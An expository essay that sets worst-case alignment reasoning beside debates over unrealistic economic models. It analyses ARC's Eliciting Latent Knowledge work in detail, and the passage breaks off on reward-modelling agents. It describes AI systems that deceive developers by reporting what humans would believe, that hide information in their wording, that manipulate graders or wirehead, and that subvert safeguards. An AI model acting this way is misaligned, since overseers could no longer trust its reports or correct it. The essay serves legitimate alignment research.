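# Worst-case reasoning in AI alignment theory and the problem of unrealistic models

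## Worst-case guarantees, measured populations and the complaint about unrealistic models

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, including on tasks where nobody can check the work. Researchers who use worst-case reasoning judge a training method by its result in the least favourable situation within a stated range, and may reject the method over a single failure that will probably never occur. Other researchers judge a method by its results on the systems that training is likely to produce, and the worst cases can look contrived to them. Economists have faced a similar objection to their models since at least the 1950s, and the distinctions they and their critics drew in that debate apply quite well to alignment.

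### One training score, many models

The disagreement starts from how neural networks are trained. A developer supplies examples or a score instead of writing the network's behaviour directly, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the outputs fit. Many different parameter settings fit equally well. Suppose human graders score an AI assistant's answers. One network earns high marks by giving correct answers, and another by giving answers that graders will believe. As long as the graders can spot every mistake, the two networks behave alike and the graders' scores are the same for both. The networks first differ on a question where a false answer is more convincing than the correct one.

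Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, describes an extreme version of the same problem. Modern networks typically have considerably more parameters than training examples, so training could produce a network that in effect memorises its data and learns nothing that helps with new cases. In practice, state-of-the-art networks do surprisingly well on new cases. Roughgarden thinks the explanation likely lies in special properties of real-world data and of the training algorithms.

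An alignment researcher can respond to that gap with a guarantee, an argument that the method works for every model in some range that fits the data. The researcher then doesn't need to know which of these models training will produce. The range cannot include every model that fits, because some behave arbitrarily on inputs outside the training set and no method could cover them all, so theorists restrict themselves to plausible models. In the builder–breaker method, for instance, one side proposes a training method and the other describes a plausible case where it fails.

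The alternative to a worst-case guarantee is evidence about the agent population, meaning which agents actually arise and how often. For AI, these are the models that a training process tends to produce. On this view, there is a good case for a method that works on nearly all of them, even if someone can describe a model that would defeat it.

### The complaint about economic models

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that the realism of its assumptions is no separate test. For example, company managers may never calculate the cost of producing one more unit, but the theory that firms maximise profit succeeds if prices move as though they did. Friedman even claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions".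 Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds that the essay contains inconsistent ideas from which readers can assemble several different positions. On the usual reading, though, the defence requires a record of successful predictions, which makes it awkward to use for a theory about catastrophes that have not happened.

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, attributed Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. An economist who assumes that a government balances its budget may mean that any deficit is too small to affect the result, which is a negligibility assumption, or that the theory applies only to governments with balanced budgets, which is a domain assumption. A domain assumption is damaging if hardly any such governments exist. The statement may also be a heuristic assumption, a temporary simplification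 that makes the theory easier to develop. Because the same false statement can be harmless, restrictive or provisional, pointing out that it is false does not show what is wrong with it.

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, added to this list the tractability assumption, which an economist makes because they cannot carry out the analysis without it. His main case is Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth. Solow took the growth of output and subtracted the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of costs. These shares depend on marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of output, which statistical agencies do not normally report. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost and shares of income, which economists can observe, can stand in for shares of cost. He also assumed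 constant returns to scale, so that the cost shares add up to one and capital's share follows from labour's.

Suppose that labour receives 60 per cent of income and that firms charge 25 per cent above marginal cost. Labour's true cost share is then 1.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. In a boom, labour per unit of capital rises by 4 per cent and output per unit of capital by 3 per cent. Solow's formula assumes perfect competition, so it weights labour by its income share and gives productivity growth of 3 − 0.60 × 4 = 0.6 per cent. With the true cost share as the weight, growth is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, so the measured growth comes entirely from the assumption about competition.

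Something like this seems to have happened with American data. Measured productivity growth rose in booms and fell in recessions, and Robert Hall argued in the 1980s that market power made the pattern at least partly spurious. Hall's evidence is weaker than it looks, because he replaced the assumption of perfect competition with the assumption that productivity growth is constant apart from random deviations. He then chose a mark-up just high enough to remove the link between productivity and the business cycle, so his procedure attributed the whole cyclical pattern to the mark-up. Werner Roeger's 1995 result is more convincing because his method needs no assumption about productivity growth. He studied two versions of Solow's measure that should agree in theory but differ in practice, and the mark-up accounted for more than 90 per cent of the difference.

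A modelling artefact is a conclusion that disappears when a tractability assumption is replaced with an equally reasonable one. Researchers can test for artefacts by varying these assumptions and checking which results still hold. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists already do much of this when they refine a model.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends economists against the crude version of the complaint but makes a more serious one. In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Cartwright (2007) compares objecting to unrealistic assumptions as such to objecting that Galileo rolled his balls down an unusually smooth plane. The smoothness removes friction and makes the effect of gravity easier to see. She worries about assumptions that remove no disturbance and that theorists make because they cannot derive anything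 without them.

Cartwright's worked example is a 1992 model by the economist Christopher Pissarides. In the model, people lose skills while unemployed, employers who expect less skilled applicants create fewer jobs, and so unemployment persists. To derive this, Pissarides had to show that a worker's chance of finding a job in one period depends on the chance in the period before, and that this dependence vanishes if nobody loses skills. In *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, Cartwright (2002) lists sixteen assumptions in the basic model. For example, there are two overlapping generations of fixed and equal size, and each spends two periods in the job market. Every job lasts one period. An older worker who was unemployed in the previous period produces a fixed fraction of what other workers produce.

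Under these assumptions, employers' expected profits depend on how many applicants have lost skills, which depends on last period's chance of finding work. The number of jobs employers open then depends on last period's chance multiplied by this period's, and this produces persistence. In a later version of the model, the product cannot enter through the number of jobs, so Pissarides had to choose his assumptions about how workers search in just the right way to bring it back.

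Cartwright's explanation is that everyday concepts such as unemployment have few exact logical consequences, whereas "force" in physics has many. Economists who want rigorous deductions therefore have to "put enough of the right kind of structure into the model". The deductions then hold only in special circumstances, but the economists want a lesson that does not depend on those circumstances. Nobody believes that working lives last two periods. This would be harmless if a reader of the derivation could tell how much of the conclusion depends on that assumption and how much on skill loss, but the reader cannot. Cartwright returned to the subject in her Oxford lecture of November 2025, *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, which takes up the claim that economics is exact and quotes an account of the profession in which arguing by example is not allowed.

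One answer to the complaint is calibration, which means setting a model's assumptions from measurements of the population it is meant to describe. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott brought the practice into macroeconomics in 1982. Nobody can run experiments on a national economy, as Prescott and Kydland (1994) point out in *The Computational Experiment*, but an economist can build a model economy and compute how the people in it behave. The results are only as reliable as the measurements used. Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, doubted that studies of households and firms gave economists a ready supply of suitable estimates. They wanted modellers to report routinely how uncertain the parameters were and how far the results depended on the model's form. The second request matters more for Cartwright's complaint, because an economist could put a perfectly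 measured rate of skill loss into Pissarides's model and the workers in it would still live for only two periods.

### Models for describing and models for designing

So far the complaint concerns models that describe something. Theorists also build models to help them choose or invent a method, and it is less clear how realistic these models need to be. Roughgarden draws a related contrast between reasons for analysing algorithms. Sometimes the analyst works like a natural scientist, starting from an observed fact, such as the speed of a popular algorithm, and looking for a model that explains it. At other times the analyst works like an engineer and wants a theory that accurately predicts whether an algorithm will perform well in a given application. Roughgarden also lists a third aim, inventing new algorithms, for which a standard for judging algorithms can be useful even when it predicts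 their performance poorly.

A false description can still be a good basis for design, as a bridge load test shows. Before a bridge opens, engineers might park loaded lorries across it end to end, in a pattern that ordinary traffic will never produce. Nobody objects to this, because a bridge that carries that weight should carry anything lighter, and the engineers don't have to forecast the next fifty years of traffic.

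That inference holds only if the test load is at least as demanding as the real ones in every respect that matters. Parked lorries press downwards, so a bridge that passes the test may still sway dangerously in a crosswind. An engineer who insists on absurd loads will also reject sound bridges or build needlessly expensive ones. An unrealistic case is therefore acceptable in design when success there implies success in the cases that will occur, and when the extra safety outweighs these drawbacks. Neither condition holds automatically for a worst case in alignment.

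Roughgarden writes that if worst-case analysis has any model of the data, it is Murphy's Law, in which an adversary waits for the designer to choose an algorithm and then picks the input on which it performs worst. Outside security applications, he considers this "a rather paranoid and incoherent way to think about a computational problem". Alignment researchers disagree about whether training an AI system resembles a security application.

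### Two decision rules

The two approaches correspond to different rules for choosing a method. Write *V*(*m*, *s*) for the chance that method *m* avoids catastrophe when training produces a model of kind *s*. A worst-case analyst first fixes an uncertainty set *U*, the set of situations over which to take the worst case, and then picks the method whose lowest value in that set is highest:

$$\max_{m}\ \min_{s \in U}\ V(m,s)$$

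An average-case analyst needs a probability *p*(*s*) for each kind of model, and picks the method with the highest expected value:

$$\max_{m}\ \sum_{s} p(s)\,V(m,s)$$

Suppose that training can produce three kinds of model and that a developer must choose between methods A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of learned model | Probability | A avoids catastrophe | B avoids catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
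| Common | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Uncommon | 0.099 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 |
| *Average* | | 0.944 | 0.600 |
| *Worst case, all three kinds* | | 0 | 0.50 |
| *Worst case without the rare kind* | | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A has a much higher average score than B. A's average is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.099 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0, or about 0.944, while B's average with the same weights is 0.600. But B has the better worst case, at 0.50 compared with 0 for A. If the rare kind were removed from the uncertainty set, A would have the better worst case too.

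The average-case analyst does not need a precise figure for the rare kind. If the other two kinds keep their relative frequencies, B overtakes A only when the rare kind makes up about 41 per cent of the population, some four hundred times the figure in the table. The best reason for distrusting the average is that even a rough figure may be hard to get. If a developer examined a thousand independently trained models, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none was of the rare kind, and the developer could fail to recognise any that were if they behaved well under examination.

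Under the worst-case rule, probability has no influence. The rare kind decides the choice in B's favour whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, as long as the analyst includes it in the set. The analyst therefore still has to judge what is realistic, but as a yes-or-no question about membership instead of a question of degree. In this example, the answer determines the choice.

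Alignment researchers differ in how difficult a case they plan for. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) labels many research agendas by "target case", meaning how difficult a situation the work is supposed to help in. At the easy end, models find it hard to deceive without practice and their written reasoning is faithful. At the worst-case end, power-seeking is rife and models hide messages in their outputs. "Pessimistic" falls in between. The review gives the worst-case label to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human supervise them, and to control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be trying to subvert the safeguards. It gives the average-case label to attacking current models to see what they do, and the pessimistic label to removing dangerous knowledge from trained models.

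The reviewers estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models' outputs at most AI companies. Its rationale rests partly on the assumption that deception is hard without practice. They estimate that between one and ten work on heuristic explanations, a worst-case agenda that seeks formal explanations of what networks do. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and call the labels their best guess. The worst-case label also describes the world that researchers are preparing for, which need not match the decision rule they use. For example, it covers tests for deception in existing models, which are experiments and don't involve taking a minimum over a set of possible models.

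Worst-case theorists have a reply that Pissarides did not. They claim only that a method fails in some possible case, so pointing out that the case is rare does not refute them. But someone still has to describe that case, decide that it is plausible enough to count, and simplify it until the analysis works. Cartwright found that structure enters economic models at these same steps. Worst-case reasoning in alignment may therefore be open to the complaint about unrealistic models too, if its worst cases depend on artificial assumptions of their own.

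## Eliciting latent knowledge: counterexamples from a simplified predictor

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the worst-case approach as a working method in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). He starts from a failure he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Most techniques for preventing this depend on unsettled facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change as they get larger. Christiano wants a technique that works however those facts turn out. It also has to be competitive, meaning that it requires few extra resources compared with training an equally capable AI without it. He accepts an algorithm only if nobody can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment.

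Christiano admits that this is a much higher standard and may be impossible to meet, but he thinks aiming for it could be easier in some ways than aiming for something that works in practice. Thinking of one way an algorithm might fail usually takes less time than working out how it would behave, so a theorist can get through many ideas quickly. The theorist can also work with simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to handle those too. And an algorithm designed against a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can yet describe. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that meets this standard at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of research to continue.

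Christiano sets a low standard for plausibility, accepting any story that contradicts nothing he knows about the world. When a commenter asked how compelling a story had to be, he answered that he treats one as "basically plausible until proven implausible". Another commenter asked whether this differed from ordinary paranoia, which would admit anything logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that plausibility was a spectrum and that he saw no need to draw a firm line, since the most plausible remaining failure could become less believable over time. A strict worst-case rule would not take degrees of plausibility into account.

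### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the method to a single problem and lays out the reasoning at length. The problem, called ELK, is how to train an AI to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond and has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that should follow. Humans score samples of this predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the system searches for actions that lead to high-scoring footage. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some keep thieves out, but others might swap the diamond for a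 fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the resulting footage would score just as well.

To predict the false picture correctly, though, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a reporter, an added part of the network that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is blatant and humans can label the answers with confidence. The developer then hopes the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

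"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines this proposal as one round of the builder–breaker game. The builder's strategy is to train on easy questions. The breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the humans might reason. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then object that the breaker's story is implausible and ask for more detail until it either proves consistent or contradicts itself. If it is consistent, the builder needs a new strategy. Otherwise, the breaker needs a new story. To win, the breaker must also show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew it was wrong, which rules out arguments about whether an object assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

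In the test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the values of some variables, the rules of probability yield the likely values of the rest. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first stretch of footage, infers the others, and reads off the second stretch. The humans reason with a different Bayes net. Theirs might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

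The intended reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. For example, it might search every point in space for the diamond and then pick the human description that fits the diamond's location. The unwanted reporter, the human simulator, ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed and runs only the footage and the actions through the human Bayes net to get the answer a person would give.

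| What happens | Footage shows | Human's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows. In each case, *o* is the footage and actions, *z* is the state the predictor infers, *H*(*o*) is the human's answer and *T*(*z*) is the translator's. Humans supply the labels, so the label is *H*(*o*). The simulator also outputs *H*(*o*), so its error rate is zero whatever the humans believe. The translator's error rate is the share of cases in which *T*(*z*) differs from *H*(*o*). If the predictor is right about the diamond, these are exactly the cases the humans got wrong.

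On 10,000 easy cases with correct labels, both reporters score 100 per cent. Now suppose that the humans mislabel 1 per cent of the cases because the same trick fools them each time. The simulator repeats all 100 mistakes and still scores 100 per cent. The translator gives the correct answer, loses a mark each time and scores 99 per cent, so training that rewards only agreement with the labels will favour the simulator. (The mistakes do have to follow a pattern. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong key, neither reporter can anticipate it.)

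Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them. Developers could penalise only answers that a human confidently considers wrong, or train another AI to point out how the human might be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues also note that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. At one in 100,000, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that every label was correct.

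With perfect labels the two reporters do equally well, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says only that it is not obvious which one training would find. It treats this as enough to reject the strategy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved formal versions of both results. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between optimal agents may produce the simulator. The paper assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, so its result does not need the mismatch between two Bayes nets.

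The second theorem does not show how often training would produce the simulator. Real training algorithms probably produce some solutions more often than others that fit equally well. Roughgarden thought the algorithms' special properties partly explain why networks generalise to new cases at all, and those properties might make either reporter more likely.

### What the later counterexamples assume

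The builder first tries to get better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then record what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

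The breaker replies with a simulator that reasons like a more diligent observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter fits the new labels but fails later, when the AI uses an attack that depends on something missing from the human Bayes net, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that can be used to corrupt a computer's memory. The counterexample therefore assumes that the AI understands something relevant that no human does, and that a reporter can run through the human hypotheses without too much computation. Neither assumption seems far-fetched for a very capable system.

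Next the builder proposes that AI assistants help the humans run experiments and weigh arguments until they understand what the predictor has learned. "Eliciting latent knowledge" grants the builder that the assistants are honest and work well. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, may acquire knowledge much more efficiently than any process that humans can follow. The paper compares training a more powerful AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could well take far more resources.

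This story rules out the builder's method only because the method has to be competitive. According to Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, humans could eventually understand the missing facts with enough time or AI assistance, but not within the computing budget. A developer who could use a hundred times as much compute might therefore let humans reach that understanding, and the counterexample doesn't show that this would fail.

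The limit on how much a solution can handicap a developer matters more than any assumption about Bayes nets. Its justification is also of a different kind, since it rests on the risk that a developer who accepts a large handicap will lose to one who doesn't. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one contributor accepted that forcing the predictor to use human concepts might work in practice, if it reduced performance only slightly and developers coordinated to avoid the riskier approach, but said that ARC was not looking for a solution of that form. Whether AI companies would coordinate depends on those companies and the governments that regulate them, so describing a possible predictor doesn't help answer that question.

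The builder's last attempt at better labels is imitative generalisation, a speculative method that searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let humans make the best predictions. If gradient descent finds better models than science does, humans can adopt them. The breaker then supposes that the best model for prediction has no variables for diamonds or robbers. Humans who adopted it could predict the footage very well but would have no obvious way to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They could not say how to match the parts of every possible model to familiar objects, but they do not think the problem is hopeless, because people who could inspect the model might still recognise the correspondence.

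Christiano had already tried an extreme version of this case in *My research methodology*. In his story, an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. It reads its training data from the simulated computer that stores it and never learns how atoms relate to people or diamonds. A human model that predicts the same data must contain all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about diamonds would complicate that model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out.

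The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it cannot simulate itself in that much detail. Christiano repaired the story by letting the AI model some parts of the world in rough, high-level terms. He thought the same difficulty returned, because those terms could still be lower-level than human ones, or alien to humans.

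Like economists testing for a modelling artefact, Christiano replaced an impossible assumption with a more reasonable one and found that his conclusion still held. But the change weakened his argument. In the original story, facts about diamonds could not improve any prediction because the atoms already accounted for everything. An AI that reasons in approximations leaves some things unexplained, and including a human concept might help to predict them. Christiano judged that the failure was "probably something that could actually happen", but he did not derive it as explicitly as he had in the original story.

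Better labels do not reliably separate the two reporters, so "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" turns to penalties based on how a reporter works, starting with complexity. A complexity penalty might favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. The breaker responds by making the predictor larger.

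Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the simulator takes 1,000 units regardless of the predictor's size, and describing the translator takes one unit for every hundred of the predictor's variables. If the predictor has 50,000 variables, the translator takes 500 units and the penalty selects it. If the predictor has 500,000, the translator takes 5,000 units and the penalty selects the simulator. The strategy fails because the breaker can choose a predictor with more than 100,000 variables, above which the simulator is always shorter to describe.

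This is a better counterexample than the original tie. The breaker no longer says merely that training could produce the simulator, but describes a case in which a stated preference for simplicity would produce it. In exchange, the breaker has to assume a predictor of a particular kind. The other penalties lead to further assumptions:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | What the breaker assumes |
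|---|---|---|
| Long computations | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred | The predictor is enormous, and imitating human inference well enough is cheap |
| Using results that the predictor computes late | The simulator needs the finished footage | The predictor can sometimes tell what humans will believe before it can tell what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator fits only one predictor | The predictor has a short description, which a simulator can store and check |
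| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | Some cheap strategy makes false answers look consistent |

"Eliciting latent knowledge" illustrates the odd-sounding assumption about late results with an example. A robber rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can work out that humans will believe the diamond is safe, but it cannot yet tell whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops at this point answers sooner than an honest one. The report presents the argument about consistency with much less confidence, calling it "very far from watertight", and describes the approach based on computation time as more promising than anything its authors had tried before.

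For the contest, ARC listed nine features of the test case and asked for strategies that would work when all nine were present at once. The list is the closest thing to a stated uncertainty set for ELK. For example, the predictor can be arbitrarily large, translating it can be arbitrarily complex, and some tampering leaves no trace that any later action could reveal. ARC wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice" and invited contestants to argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

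The requirements on the predictor may be inconsistent. It has to be so large that translating it takes unlimited work, yet its description has to be shorter than the human model's. One of ARC's examples is a predictor built on simple physical laws that govern a computationally demanding simulation. This is close to the simulator of atoms that Christiano had found to be impossible, and Christiano and colleagues concede that they could not scale up their physics example forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. ARC's other example, a few simple rules of thought that apply very widely, avoids this problem but is much vaguer.

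### Whether a refutation has to be realistic

Christiano and colleagues raise the obvious objection under the heading "Isn't this oversimplified and unrealistic?" They agree that any real predictor will be messy. It might use rough rules of thumb, keep different models for different situations, or rely on algorithms that nobody has thought of. But inference in a Bayes net is a plausible way of reasoning about some parts of the world some of the time, and the test case is logically consistent and physically possible. The training strategy would therefore have to work for such a predictor, however unlikely it is.

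This is correct as a point of logic. The builder wants to show that a strategy produces an honest reporter for every plausible predictor. One exception refutes that claim, even if it isn't typical, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd. A breaker can therefore describe a Bayes net without drawing any conclusion about actual AI systems. Pissarides could not have argued this way, because he wanted to learn something about actual unemployment.

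But the breaker has to show both that the predictor is possible and that training with it is liable to produce the bad reporter. The second requires more than a bad reporter that fits the data. Otherwise, the breaker could defeat any strategy with a reporter that answers honestly until some future date and lies from then on, even though there is no reason why training would find it. The human simulator is a much better candidate because it reproduces the process that generated the labels. This suggests that training might favour it, but evidence about real training could strengthen or weaken that case. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has criticised worst-case arguments on similar grounds. The first round of the game shows that the builder has no good argument that the strategy works, but it doesn't show that the strategy would fail, even with the Bayes-net predictor.

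ARC's expectations for small problems fit this reading. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a toy grid world in which a robot pushes rocks around to stop a robber from taking a diamond. ARC saw "very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn" there and expected straightforward training to work. In the invented example above, the translator also has the advantage when the predictor is small. The simulator's advantage comes from assumptions about size and complexity, not from the fact that both reporters fit the data.

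Christiano and colleagues also doubt that the messiness of a realistic predictor would make honest reporters easier to train. They think such a predictor would probably use something like Bayesian inference alongside other strategies, and they found similar counterexamples in every other simple test case they considered. Christiano had given a similar answer to people who objected that real networks do not learn to simulate physics or to deduce conclusions from axioms. He expected powerful networks to take many steps that resemble those simple kinds of reasoning, and he had seen no alignment technique that worked because a network was complicated. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can interpret, but less likely to have that property in every part.

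These are claims about actual AI systems, so realism does matter here. Christiano may well be right that complexity alone doesn't help, but a strategy could also rely on some specific regularity that trained networks have and the toy predictor lacks. Christiano and colleagues consider it possible that language models "mostly think in terms of the same concepts as humans". If so, the translation might stay short however large the network becomes, and the argument from complexity would no longer apply. They also consider it possible that networks do some of their thinking in quite alien ways and will become harder to understand as they improve. Researchers can study by experiment which of these is true, but a worst-case argument doesn't help to decide.

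The defence is weaker for the humans in the test case, who also reason with a Bayes net. When a commenter asked why this was a sensible model of people, Cotra replied that it extended the worst-case assumption. Beings who reasoned this way would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and nobody would want alignment to fail for them. This reasoning is sound for future AI systems, because nobody knows how they will reason and any possible design might turn up. But humans already exist, so a strategy would be acceptable if it worked for every AI and every actual human and failed only for imaginary people. The authors' better reply was that they knew of no concrete model of human reasoning for which their arguments failed. The training strategies also don't mention Bayes nets, so a builder may exploit any other ability that people have.

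The commenter then pointed out that if messier minds are harder to handle, as the authors believe, the Bayes net is not the worst case, and a strategy that handles it might fail on the minds that actually arise. The authors answered that the game has many rounds, so once a builder solves the Bayes-net case, the breaker can come back with something more complicated. They used the Bayes net because it was easy to think about and already defeated every strategy they could see.

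This reply is fair, but it means that we learn much more from a failure in the game than from a success. A strategy that fails on an easy case has no guarantee, so the builder can drop it, while one that succeeds only moves on to a harder case. There is no fixed last round. The game ends when nobody can think of another counterexample, which depends on who is looking and for how long. Christiano accepts this. He never expected a proof of safety, and at best hoped for convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them. He compared this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers did not yet have precise definitions and worked with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

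### The contest and the forecast

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held its contest in January and February 2022 and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. To win one, a contestant had to propose a strategy that survived all the existing counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, with $70,000 going to eight of them. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It gave nobody the full $50,000, which it had offered for a promising idea that it had not considered or that needed a new idea to break. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already thought about.

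ARC answered each main family of proposals with a counterexample. One contestant, Sam Marks, suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might put a false picture in front of the camera faster and faster, until the switch happens between two frames. The simulator would report every theft up to that point and then suddenly stop, while the translator would keep reporting thefts. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes, so the translator's answers could change more abruptly than the simulator's.

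The judging also shows that although any counterexample was enough for ARC to reject a strategy, ARC thought better of strategies whose counterexamples had to assume more. Many contestants wanted to reward the reporter for giving answers that were useful to a second AI. In the simplest versions, a reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this was essentially always possible and gave these versions only honourable mentions. Better versions restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency. To find a counterexample to those, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide information in its answers about things the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded these versions prizes.

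ARC rejected some proposals using counterexamples it was not fully certain about. Two proposals would have compressed the predictor's knowledge so that a reporter could answer questions but could not work out what humans would believe. ARC's counterexample required a very efficient compression that itself used human simulation, and it was not clear that any computer could carry this out. ARC noted that approximations that take little computation exist in some settings, and called their availability a further pessimistic assumption. Under the rules of the game, a builder could reasonably have asked for more detail before giving up.

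A rejected strategy can still be worth trying. Some contestants proposed training the reporter on the judgements of more and more careful evaluators, hoping it would generalise to a perfect one. ARC objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate a very careful evaluator who could still be fooled. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Christiano and colleagues expected that a best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas they had rejected for failing in the worst case.

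In December 2021 they had hoped to be well on the way to solving the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why it was hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem.

Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published on 25 November 2022, proposes a new approach, which is to explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond on camera and then flag any case where that explanation does not apply. He wrote that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and that there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that the plan effectively requires progress in interpretability,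 the study of how networks work internally. This requirement may make it harder to keep the theory independent of what networks learn, and that independence was one of Christiano's original reasons for working on the worst case.

The approach has not led to a solution. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on estimating networks' behavior from their weights. A reviewer of *ARC's first technical report*, the post that introduced ELK, admired the work and described the problem as still open.

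After five years, the game has produced neither a strategy that survives nor a general account of why strategies fail, which Christiano would also have counted as a victory. This is more informative than his missing a goal to which he gave a 25 per cent chance, which is weak evidence about his judgement. A theorem by Friedl and colleagues comes closest to a general account, but it applies only to strategies that depend on an agent's behaviour and treat equally capable agents alike. ARC had already told contestants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that a solution would have to look inside the network.

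## The agent that models its own feedback: how likely must a counterexample be?

The human simulator belongs to a wider family of counterexamples. An AI trained on feedback could learn what its developers intend, but the same feedback could also teach it to model how the feedback works and pursue good feedback for its own sake. Such an agent might manipulate its graders or seize control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, which researchers call wireheading. The alignment researcher Abram Demski discussed this family in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), and he and Alex Turner argued in the comments about how much an improbable counterexample should count.

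Demski holds that reward signals "cannot possibly rule out wireheaders". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards only for situations it is actually in, so every reward will agree with the hypothesis that the only valuable thing is the reward circuit's output. Demski mentions a partial remedy from Tom Everitt and co-authors, in which people also rate hypothetical situations and can give a low rating to one where the agent has tampered with its reward. That refutes the simple hypothesis, but the agent might then care about the ratings themselves and try to manipulate the people who give them.

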